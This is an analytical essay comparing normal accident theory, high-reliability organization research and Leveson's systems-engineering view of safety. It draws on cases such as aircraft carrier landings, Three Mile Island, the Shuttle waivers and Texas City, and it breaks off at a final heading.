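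A ship's captain traditionally has great authority and a reason to take chances to meet the owner's schedule. Insurance reduces the owner's losses, and an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another. The victims are mostly sailors, who are poorly organized as a workforce, or people who live on polluted coasts. Regulators can also be weak. Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the US Coast Guard had renewed the captain's certificate without checking his driving record, which showed three suspensions for driving while intoxicated. The Coast Guard had also downgraded its radar to save money.

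Perrow reported in 1982 that increasingly sophisticated navigation aids had failed to reduce accidents, and that "radar assisted collisions" were now happening. The American shipping industry responded with more automation. European shipping companies began to design equipment for the whole bridge crew and trained junior officers to question a senior officer's doubtful decisions. The European response looks very much like a safety-culture programme, though it also changed the equipment.

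In aviation, bad design is more likely to hurt the people responsible for it. The DC-10 airliner had a cargo door that staff could force shut without locking it, so it seemed safe and then blew open as the aircraft climbed. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had to worry about airlines that could buy other aircraft, passengers who could choose other airlines, independent investigators and the courts. The navy's boiler crews had no such choices. But these pressures worked slowly. The door blew open three times despite repeated warnings, and the third time everyone aboard a full aircraft died near Paris. Aviation's advantage seems to come more from how it responds to disasters than from foreseeing them.

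Pilots also have more status than most operators, and their union can afford to investigate any accident blamed on pilot error. Perrow cites the Air New Zealand airliner that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The official inquiry blamed the pilots, but in 1981 a royal commission reversed that finding and blamed the airline. Operators at nuclear and chemical plants could do far more damage than pilots, but they had lower pay, less formal training and less influence over design.

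Perrow turned this contrast into a list of conditions in 1994. In an error-avoiding system:

- People have experience of operating at the present scale.
- They also have plenty of experience with the critical phase of the operation, such as take-off and landing.
- The industry collects information on errors.
- Elites are exposed to the risk. Chief executives and members of Congress, for example, fly a great deal.
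- Organizations have control over their members.
- The surrounding field is dense with other organizations, including rival firms, regulators and interest groups.

Perrow argued that a system missing any of these conditions becomes error-neutral or error-inducing. He based this strong claim on a handful of industries, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which conditions matter most. Some of the conditions, such as experience and error reports, help people learn, and any advocate of safety culture would want them. Others, such as exposed elites and outside organizations, give people a reason to act on what they learn, even when it is expensive. Control over members is harder to interpret, because the navy had a great deal of it and its boilers still exploded.

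Perrow particularly emphasized the role of outside organizations. In 1999, he recommended giving external stakeholders a larger role in accident investigations, to create a "dense network of independent organizations that keeps the risky system honest". He thought secret intelligence agencies were especially vulnerable to complexity and the least likely to accept such changes.

### Silbey's case against safety culture

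In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey applied a similar analysis to safety culture itself. She begins by identifying three different things people mean by "culture" when they talk about safety.

Silbey objects to some writers' treatment of culture as a cause, in which shared attitudes make people behave safely and a survey can measure those attitudes. She argues that culture is the context in which people make sense of what they do, and that they constantly remake it by acting, so it can't be a separate force that pushes them towards safety. A survey that adds up individual opinions gives managers information about individuals, and encourages them to look for the remedy in individuals too.

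High-reliability theorists tend to treat culture as something an organization can engineer through training, backups and habits of close attention. Silbey finds this view less crude but thinks it still assumes a uniform culture that managers can adjust. She also complains that when an organization with all the recommended features proves unsafe, its admirers either blame poor management or change the criteria.

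Silbey favours the view that culture is emergent: it grows out of everyone's daily practice, and nobody can install it or predict its effects with confidence. People get through a working day by treating most odd events as examples of something familiar, and this habit can keep them from noticing a developing disaster. If this is right, culture matters a great deal to safety, but trying to engineer it is a poor way to make a system safer.

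Silbey also links safety culture to a shift in responsibility for accidents. From the nineteenth century onwards, regulators, insurers, unions and courts gradually spread the cost of industrial accidents across firms and society, which gave many of them a financial reason to prevent accidents. Politicians and judges began to dismantle that arrangement in the 1980s, and talk of safety culture spread at the same time. Silbey found 570 references to it in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. She says deregulation and this talk fit together, since both shift responsibility to individuals for risks that institutions used to share, but she does not say that one caused the other. Those individuals are often the workers with the least authority, who may know about a hazard and still be unable to persuade anyone above them. Yet Silbey found hardly any mention of power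 in the literature that promotes safety culture.

The counts are weak evidence, since the phrase was new in the 1980s and could be expected to spread. Her cases are better evidence. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries, two years before INSAG used the phrase. Eight months after Bhopal, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Federal inspectors had earlier found that plant in good order, but after the accident they cited hundreds of long-standing violations.

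Silbey's fullest example is the 2005 accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. BP had also judged safety largely by individual injury rates, which were improving, so it missed the danger in how it designed and managed the plant.

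The Texas City case also counts against a sweeping version of Silbey's argument. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times, and it held the corporate board responsible. INSAG had also addressed many of its demands to senior managers in 1991. Her other example, the 1988 collision near London's Clapham Junction that killed 35 people, is less convincing. She says the judge's recommendations concentrated on the labourers, but one recommendation was to end excessive overtime, which is largely up to managers. Silbey concedes that talk of culture need not shift responsibility downwards, but her cases suggest that it easily can when the company decides what went wrong.

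### Does power replace the original theory?

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that attempts to expand the theory by adding interest groups and power replace it instead. The objection has some force, because Perrow originally claimed that complexity and tight coupling produce accidents even when everyone means well. If a disaster happened because the owners saved money on safety, complexity and coupling may add nothing to the explanation, and the same explanation would apply to the collapse of a simple mine. Silbey says that the political scientist Scott Sagan "extended" Perrow's model when he added competing interests in his work on nuclear weapons, but on Hopkins's view he replaced it.

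The best answer is that there are two theories, which explain different things. Perrow recalled in 2012 that he was already analysing organizations in terms of power when he took up Three Mile Island, and quickly decided that "something other than power was at work here". Complexity and coupling explain how a few small failures can grow into a disaster that nobody wanted. Power helps explain why somebody built the system that way, why nobody changed it and who took the blame. Both theories apply to the choice of design, because closely integrated systems are quick to build and efficient to run, and the people who gain from this are often not the ones at risk. Perrow's papers of 1981 and 1982 already discuss power, so he did not add it later to rescue a failing theory.

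By 2012 Perrow had concluded that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez*, BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima were all management failures, which complexity and coupling had aided but not caused. At Fukushima, the power company eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The structural theory therefore no longer explains most of the famous disasters, and the theory that does is close to the view of Perrow's opponents, the advocates of safety culture, who also believe that managers who ignore warnings cause accidents. They would try to make those managers care more about safety, while Perrow would change what the managers stand to gain by neglecting it.

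## The high-reliability position: organizations that almost never fail

Perrow drew most of his conclusions from accidents. In 1984, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study hazardous organizations that hardly seemed to have any. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes their starting puzzle. Existing research, including Perrow's book, implied that such organizations would fail sooner or later, but some were doing much better than that.

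### The fieldwork

The group had three founders. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps and, like Perrow, had contributed to the presidential commission's work on Three Mile Island. Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts taught organizational behaviour at Berkeley's business school. They first studied the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

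Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third was in the tower, learning how to launch and recover aircraft. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use at first because the researchers didn't yet know enough to ask good questions.

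La Porte and Paula Consolini published the group's best-known figures in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). American air traffic controllers were handling aircraft more than 75 million times a year. In five years, no two aircraft had collided in the air while both were under positive radar control, meaning that controllers were tracking and directing them. One aircraft carrier had no deck accidents during a six-month deployment with about 16,000 arrested landings, in which a cable on the deck catches a hook on the aircraft. Aircraft being moved around the deck touched each other in only about one move in 7,000.

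Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, since that rate would give a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Five years of air traffic control, or 375 million handlings, suggest a collision rate below about 1 in 125 million. For 16,000 landings the limit is only about 1 in 5,300, which would mean an average of three accidents per deployment of that size. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, put a typical deployment at 8,000 to 10,000 landings, which would make a single accident-free deployment even weaker evidence. A few good years at one nuclear plant are almost no evidence about accidents as rare as a meltdown.

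The group had also picked organizations it already believed to be reliable and had no unreliable ones for comparison, so its members could describe what these organizations did but couldn't be sure which practices prevented accidents. Roberts illustrates the problem with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army gun crew. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with an arm out and a clenched fist, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier was holding the horses. Roberts thinks that high-reliability organizations probably have some obsolete routines too.

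### A carrier landing

Rochlin and colleagues considered carrier flight operations closer to the limits of what is possible than anything else the group studied. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes within 40 months. The crew works on a moving deck among live bombs, running engines and aircraft taking on fuel.

Before an aircraft lands, the deck crew has to park the others so that the landing area is clear and the parked aircraft don't block one another. One of the researchers tried this on the handlers' scale model and jammed the deck so badly that on the real ship an aircraft would have had to go over the side.

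The crew also has to set the arresting gear for the speed and weight of each arriving aircraft. Four arresting engines below deck absorb the pull when a cable catches the aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Four teams in different compartments set the engines by hand. The control tower and the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot in from the edge of the deck, both repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening.

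To outsiders the constant talk sounds incoherent. Experienced crew members listen mainly for anything that doesn't fit, and they react almost at once when they hear it. If there is a problem, the landing signal officer can wave the aircraft off to try again. The pilot goes to full power on touching down, in case the hook misses every cable. Once the aircraft has stopped, the crew clears it away and prepares for the next one. On a busy day the teams make between 600 and 1,000 engine settings, enough for 150 to 250 landings.

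The teams work in different compartments to guard against common-mode failure, since four teams in one room might all copy the same mistake. Rochlin and colleagues argue that with the teams apart, all four settings can be wrong together only if the error comes from the tower, so the tower has several checks of its own. This is a good reply to Perrow's argument about backups, though the protection depends at least as much on the ship's layout as on anyone's attitude.

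The researchers were aboard the *Enterprise* in April 1987 for its 250,000th arrested landing. By then the ship had made about a million engine settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. But the estimate relies on people's memories. The Navy also did not document errors that somebody corrected in time, so it is hard to tell whether the cross-checks caught mistakes every day or were seldom needed.

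### How these organizations stay reliable

The group's most surprising finding was that authority on a carrier shifts with conditions. In routine periods, people follow the steep formal hierarchy. When the pace of work rises, whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decisions, whatever their rank. In an emergency, people switch to roles they have rehearsed. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking permission. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praise a sailor for being right.

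This is direct evidence against Perrow's claim that an organization can't combine central control with local judgment. But the sailor's discretion is mainly a power to stop, which is usually safe for a while on a flight deck, though aircraft waiting to land are burning fuel. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option, because continuing the water injection and cutting it both seemed dangerous. The arrangement can also break down quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing vessel, partly because crew members whose job was to question the captain did not. Roberts (2003), in *HRO Has Prominent History*, says the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours.

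Carriers also have overlapping checks in almost everything they do. A second crew member watches many tasks, and some people in the combat centre only keep track of what others are doing. A ship has no room for a duplicate of every department, so it relies on people who know several jobs and can take over a task if another unit fails. Not all of its spare capacity makes the ship safer. Carriers take as many aircraft and spares as they can, in case of breakdowns or combat losses, and Rochlin and colleagues acknowledge that the deck would be much less dangerous with fewer.

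Training never stops, partly because the crew keeps changing. Nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another, and long-serving petty officers carry experience from ship to ship. Rochlin and colleagues came to think that the turnover helped, because newcomers question old routines and nobody has time to become complacent. This can't be a general rule, since air traffic control and the electricity utility emphasized stable teams and long experience. The evidence for training itself is better. On one carrier the group followed, the Navy cut two weeks from the preparations for deployment to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment increase.

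People in these organizations were unusually willing to report errors, and their superiors rewarded them for it. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* gives two examples from later work by the psychologist Karl Weick and colleagues. A sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft, and an engineer who admitted an expensive mistake received champagne. The same work cites a 1996 study in which better-led nursing units reported more errors, apparently because the nurses felt freer to admit them. If that is right, a rise in reported errors can be a good sign, and a company that rewards managers for low counts may be discouraging them from learning about errors.

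All this costs money, and La Porte and Consolini described budgets that put reliability ahead of short-term efficiency. Spare staff and practice time look like waste until something goes wrong. But the Navy's commitment had limits, as the shortened training showed, and Rochlin and colleagues warned that its "can-do" officers were reluctant to admit a ship wasn't ready. Their article appeared in the Navy's journal and argued for protecting time at sea, so it was partly a plea to keep the conditions it described.

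Not all of these practices are cultural. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reports that in 1990 Roberts matched such practices to Perrow's two dangers, complexity and tight coupling. Continuous training, direct sources of information and jobs that kept functions separate helped against complexity. Redundancy, bargaining between units and a differentiated hierarchy helped against tight coupling. For systems with both, her answers included a culture of reliability. Separating functions and adding redundancy are structural changes, and Perrow could have recommended some of them himself.

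### Weick's argument for culture

Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers soon after they started, thought culture could resolve Perrow's dilemma about central control and local judgment. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), he argued that an organization can centralize the assumptions people use and leave the decisions to them. It first trains everyone to see problems in similar ways and share the same priorities. People can then act without orders or constant supervision, and their actions will still fit together because they started from the same premises.

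On a flight deck, for example, when a sailor stops operations, the tower, the pilots and the rest of the deck crew all know what the signal means and what to do next. Each acts locally, but the result looks much as if they were following a central plan. A written procedure could achieve some of this coordination, but only for events foreseen when it was written, whereas people who share a purpose may cope with something new.

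The weakness is that everyone can share a false premise, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they worried about overfilling the pressurizer. In such cases a strong culture is a source of common-mode failure, because more people with the same training do not provide an independent check.

Weick argued that organizations must increase "human complexity" to match the complexity of their systems, according to *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. They need people who communicate well and notice different things, as well as people who share premises. These aims conflict, because a crew has to agree enough to act together in seconds while still disagreeing enough to notice when the common view is wrong.

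### Five habits

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld tried to describe how people manage this from day to day. Their paper, also titled *Organizing for High Reliability*, identified five habits that together produce what they called mindfulness, an awareness of detail combined with the ability to act on it:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat a lapse or near miss as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere in the system. They also distrust a long run of success, because it makes them less attentive.
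- **Reluctance to simplify.** They resist the first convenient explanation. Organizations encourage this by rotating jobs, cross-checking conclusions and hiring people with unusual backgrounds.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They keep an up-to-date picture of what is happening across the whole operation. No individual can see everything, so they have to build it together.
- **Commitment to resilience.** They expect some surprises to get past every precaution and prepare to contain them. Informal groups may form around a problem and break up once they have solved it.
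- **Underspecification of structures.** They let decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. Weick and Sutcliffe later gave this habit its more familiar name, deference to expertise.

If the operators at Three Mile Island had been less willing to simplify, they might have paid more attention to the hot drain pipe. Someone preoccupied with failure might have asked sooner why the pressure and water level readings conflicted. But the important clue is easy to pick out in hindsight. With so many alarms sounding, operators following a rule to suspect every anomaly would still not have known which to investigate first.

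Weick and colleagues claimed that mindfulness counters the dangers Perrow described by helping people understand complexity and by loosening tight coupling. The first claim is plausible, because Perrow's definition of complexity depends partly on what people can see and understand. The second is harder to accept literally, because a steam generator boils dry at the same rate however alert the crew is. An alert crew can gain time to respond by noticing the trouble earlier, but only if the system gives some warning.

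The habits are also hard to keep up. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a one-page summary from the Finnish transport agency, describes them as lessons from a continuing "struggle for alertness". There is little evidence that they reduce accidents, and most of it comes from descriptions of admired organizations. The survey of children's hospitals by Randall and colleagues did not clearly support the habits.

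### What the group did not claim

The Berkeley researchers were more cautious than many of their followers. They presented the organizations they studied as anomalies that existing theory couldn't explain, and did not claim to have refuted Perrow. Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with turning the two theories into rivals in 1993, when he called the Berkeley group's optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic. La Porte rejected the contrast a year later and said that the group's work could count as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept this, and he also suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Bourrier defends first-hand observation of daily work but concedes that the group never described its methods very fully.

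The researchers didn't claim that these organizations were perfectly safe. Rochlin regretted the label "high reliability" because it suggested a fixed standard that an organization either met or missed, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The researchers also didn't offer a recipe for reliability. Rochlin wrote that making things work better was not the purpose of their research, and La Porte warned in 1996 that the features they had found might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability.

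In 1993 Rochlin set out six criteria for such an organization, and they are demanding:

- It must stay highly reliable to be allowed to operate at all.
- It must also deliver the performance and service that the public expects.
- It can't easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity.
- It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error might be the last trial.
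- It has to manage complex technology in real time and stay flexible enough for events that it can foresee only roughly.
- Outsiders notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately.

Few companies meet all six criteria. The group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization, and Bourrier doubts that the health system could ever be one. Several of the criteria concern the society around the organization more than the attitudes inside it, and the last is close to Perrow's view that outside organizations hold a risky industry accountable. Bourrier thinks people who adopted the theory kept its list of admirable habits and forgot the half about society.

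Roberts was also unhappy that the label had become a marketing term. In 2003 she listed some of the places that had taken up the ideas, including failing schools in Wales, an international network for bank payments, and BP. In 2001 BP had developed a programme that used the ideas to improve the "availability" of its refineries, meaning how much of the time they were able to run. But the ideas came from organizations that could not easily trade safety for output. BP's Texas City refinery had an accident in 2005, though Roberts's account does not connect the programme with that refinery.

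## The system-engineering position: safety as a property of design and control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that Perrow identified a real danger but drew too bleak a conclusion from it. She also thinks that the high-reliability theorists wrongly assumed that a system is safe if its parts are reliable. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. But they deny that accidents are inevitable just because a plant is a nuclear plant or an oil refinery, since its designers usually have some choice about how complex and tightly coupled it is. They suspect that Perrow generalized from American nuclear power, which had settled on one basic reactor design for political reasons. This is a little unfair, since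 he knew about Canada's reactors and criticized the American industry for its choice.

### Alternatives to backups

Perrow's case that accidents are inevitable relies heavily on his argument that backups can cause them, and Leveson and colleagues agree that they can. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers took comfort from a second O-ring that sealed the same booster joint as the first, but when the first ring failed, it led the second to fail too. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs.

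They object that engineers have other methods, and that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or add slack between the remaining parts. An interlock can cut the power whenever someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment. Connectors of different shapes prevent a technician from plugging a cable into the wrong socket. Some of these measures make the system simpler, so Perrow's argument about backups does not apply to them.

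But it does apply to some of the others. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew tried to slow down with reverse thrust, but the software blocked the command because its inputs indicated that the aircraft was still in the air, where reverse thrust is dangerous. The aircraft hit a mound at the end of the runway. Engineers had added the block to protect against pilot error but had not allowed for such unusual landing conditions. An interlock can therefore cause an accident much as a backup can. Leveson's reply to Perrow is stronger where engineers remove a hazard than where they add a device to guard against it. Perrow, who wanted to break risky systems into separate units, would have agreed with much of this.

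Leveson also answers Perrow's point that failures can combine in more ways than anyone can list. Her method starts from the disastrous outcomes, which are far fewer, and designs against each of them whatever its cause. The interlock on the high-voltage door protects a technician who is tired, misinformed or in a hurry, and its designer doesn't need to predict which. Dulac and colleagues similarly note that a shipbuilder can limit harm by providing lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. The containment building at Three Mile Island likewise limited the harm from an accident nobody had anticipated.

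Lifeboats don't keep a ship afloat, though, so Perrow could welcome them and still expect sinkings. Leveson herself says in *Safety III* that engineers can usually prevent many accidents but not all of them. If they can't eliminate or control a hazard, someone has to decide whether to build the system at all, or to use it only in limited circumstances. This is fairly close to Perrow's policy. The main difference is that Leveson would examine each design before rejecting it, while Perrow was willing to condemn a whole technology.

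### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be very reliable at making chemicals while it poisons its neighbours. The two aims can also conflict. In an example from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a stronger pressurized tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

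The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is Leveson's main example of an accident in which no part failed. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement caused the leg sensors to send false signals. This was expected, but the software engineers had understood that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed. The software turned off the engines too early, and the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications. A backup computer running the same software would also have turned off the engines too early. Perrow defined a normal accident as an interaction of several failures, so strictly speaking his theory doesn't cover this case, although it involves the kind of unexpected interaction he had in mind.

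Reliable performance by every person and component does not rule out accidents, though Leveson and colleagues say high-reliability theorists assume it does. The operators at Three Mile Island damaged the core by doing what they had been trained to do. Conversely, an operator who prevents a disaster by breaking a procedure is acting safely but, in engineering terms, unreliably.

This criticism is partly about what "reliability" means. The Berkeley researchers used the word for the performance of a whole organization, including its safety, and they admired carriers for letting any sailor stop operations. Dulac and colleagues themselves think other organizations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture, though they doubt the carriers were ever complex or tightly coupled. The distinction between reliability and safety is a stronger objection to the general hope that an organization will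 be safe if everyone in it does their own job well.

### Safety as control

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. It starts with constraints, the limits within which a system is safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an institution, has to keep the system within those limits. To do this, the controller needs an accurate model of the system's current state and feedback to keep that model up to date.

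An invented example shows how an accident can happen without a failure. A tank holds 1,000 litres and must not overflow. A pump fills it at 5 litres a second, and a sensor reports the level every 10 seconds. When a reading reaches 900 litres, a computer closes the inlet valve, which takes 5 seconds. At worst, one reading is just below 900 litres, the next is just below 950, and another 25 litres enter before the valve shuts. The level stops just below 975 litres, so the design is safe.

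The production department then installs a faster pump that delivers 10 litres a second. Now 100 litres can enter between readings and 50 more while the valve closes, so the level can reach almost 1,050 litres and the tank overflows. The sensor, computer, valve and pump have all worked as specified. A second sensor reporting at the same moments would make no difference. Closing the valve at 800 litres would solve the problem, because the level could then rise only to about 950. An overflow pipe leading to a large enough basin would contain a spill even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

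Leveson would also ask why the production department could change the pump without consulting whoever had set the 900-litre limit. In STAMP, managers are controllers too, as are the regulators and legislators above them, and they all need feedback. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had eliminated its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over the work did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Dulac and colleagues explain that the health minister had received no reports of a problem and so believed the water was better than it was.

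The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were closed. Leveson presents the accident as the result of people making reasonable decisions with the information they had, which seems too generous a description of the crew member who was asleep. But her criticism of the design is persuasive, because a light in the wheelhouse could have warned the captain whatever the reason for the open doors.

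STAMP shares a weakness with safety culture. Almost any accident can be called a failure of control once it has happened, so explaining past accidents convincingly is a weak test of the model. STAMP should be judged by whether it helps engineers find hazards in advance. Leveson says that analytical and empirical evaluations have found its tools much more effective than older methods, but she developed the model herself.

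### Culture and the Shuttle's waivers

Leveson takes culture seriously. In *Engineering a Safer World* she says top managers' concern for safety is the most important difference between safe and unsafe companies that are otherwise similar. Employees need to believe managers will support them if they put safety ahead of production. But she objects to vague policies such as being "mindful of weak signals", which sounds very like Weick's advice, because they don't specify what employees should do. She would rather make employees responsible for immediately reporting anything they think is unsafe.

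She also doubts that good attitudes will last when goals conflict unless something enforces them. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA's management said that safety came first. But managers in the human spaceflight programme received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. Safety work delayed launches, and cutting it had no obvious effect for years, so each cut made the next one look reasonable.

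The same pressures affected the Shuttle's formal safety requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that NASA was tracking 4,222 items in its most critical categories, which covered failures that could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about 77 percent, allowing the Shuttle to fly with the problems unresolved. More than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

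The figure of 3,233 overstates the number of faults that could have destroyed the Shuttle, because some of the items had backups and some of the waivers were obsolete. NASA reduced the number of waivers after the accident, and in Space.com's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the deputy programme manager Wayne Hale says that this eliminated "clutter and out-of-date paperwork". The clutter was itself a hazard because it made the serious waivers harder to notice.

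The Board found that NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they oversaw. It contrasted this with SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding. SUBSAFE grants very few waivers, and a programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from separate organizations. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the Navy has not lost a submarine that met SUBSAFE's requirements since the programme began in 1963.

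SUBSAFE is an unusually easy case, as Leveson and colleagues point out. Its narrow purpose rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals, since a flooded submarine can't complete any mission. It also has a strong safety culture, so its record can't show how much of its success is due to its structure. Even so, the Board concluded that NASA needed an independent technical authority with control over safety requirements and waivers. This remedy is structural because it takes those decisions away from managers who must also consider cost and schedule.

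### Who chooses the safer design?

Leveson's optimism depends on somebody being willing to pay for a safer design. In the 2009 paper, she and her colleagues accept that simple, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient, which is why engineers don't build everything that way. But in *Engineering a Safer World* she calls the conflict between safety and other goals a myth. In one of her examples, a manufacturer changed how it used its power presses so that workers' hands stayed out of danger. It expected to lose production, but output rose by 5 to 15 percent. She and her colleagues also modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon. They found that trying to speed up development would create extra rework, so it would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent while making the design much less safe.

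This evidence is fairly thin, since the first case is a single success story and the second is a simulation. Leveson's more careful claim is that safety and other goals may conflict in the short term but not in the long term. That is plausible if an organization's owners bear all the losses from its accidents, but many don't.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safer design costs an extra $10 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Over ten years it would prevent an expected $90 million of losses, so it is worth building. But if the owner would pay only 5 percent of the cost of an accident, with insurers and victims bearing the rest, the owner's expected saving is only $4.5 million. A purely self-interested owner would reject the safer design, even with a perfect analysis of the hazards.

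The dispute therefore comes back to who has the power to decide. In *Safety III*, Leveson asks of such tradeoffs, "Who makes such a decision?" and answers that engineers should explain the hazards and the stakeholders should decide. But stakeholders seldom have equal influence. The sailors who worked beside the navy's high-pressure steam pipes, for example, had a great deal at stake but did not choose the design.

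Dulac and colleagues call such decisions "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, because scientists and engineers can inform them but can't settle them. The Columbia Board faced one when it considered recommending that NASA ground the Shuttle as too risky, which Perrow's approach might have suggested. The Board was committed to continuing human space exploration, so it recommended reorganizing the programme instead.

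## Were the high-reliability examples really complex and tightly coupled?

The good record of the organizations the Berkeley group studied counts against Perrow only if they ran the kind of system he worried about. The group evidently thought they did, since Rochlin and colleagues opened their article on aircraft carriers with studies of hazardous work under tight coupling and severe time pressure. Leveson and colleagues reply that neither the carriers nor air traffic control was that kind of system. If they are right, Perrow's own theory largely explains why these organizations were safe.

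### Airspace, flight decks and grids

The objection is most convincing for air traffic control. Designers have divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and controllers hand aircraft over only at limited, well-defined points. Different kinds of traffic use different parts of the sky. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

The slack this gives depends on how the routes are laid out. At cruising height, the usual minimum distance between two aircraft at the same level is five nautical miles. At that distance, the controller has five minutes to notice if one aircraft is catching up with the other by 60 knots, but only 20 seconds if they are flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots. The system is loosely coupled because its routes and assigned heights normally prevent such head-on approaches. Perrow, who admired these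 rules, adds that almost every system that started out complex and tightly coupled has been made less so.

Dulac and colleagues' argument about aircraft carriers rests on the fact that researchers studied them in peacetime, when a ship could delay or cancel flights in bad weather, or divert aircraft, without serious consequences. The purpose of flying was to train, so few other goals competed with safety. In wartime, a carrier's commanders also have to meet the goals of a larger military operation, including speed. Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing peacetime and wartime accident rates.

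Dulac and colleagues also cite the group's own description of these organizations, in which La Porte and Consolini wrote that people "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". They conclude that the systems can't have been interactively complex, since nobody fully understands a complex system. They contrast these systems with the space shuttle, whose external tank had shed foam during launches for two decades without engineers fully understanding why. A carrier is dangerous mainly because landing on one is difficult, even though its equipment is mostly well understood.

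This last argument overstates the evidence by treating "nearly full" knowledge as perfect knowledge. In the passage they quote, these people also feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything. Knowing how each machine works is different from foreseeing how the machines will affect one another, as the researcher who jammed the model flight deck discovered.

The objection also doesn't cover every example. Leveson and colleagues mention the electricity grid among the group's cases but argue in detail only about aircraft. A grid is hard to describe as loosely coupled, because generation has to match consumption from second to second. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is even harder to exclude, since nuclear plants are Perrow's standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system. The objection therefore removes the two most famous examples but leaves these two, for which the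 published evidence of exceptional safety is much thinner.

Both sides risk circular reasoning. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, and that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". A critic who looks for slack in a system already known to be safe runs the same risk. Leveson and colleagues suggest classifying systems by their actual design features rather than by industry. That would help, provided the people classifying them don't know the accident record.

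### What the Berkeley group could answer

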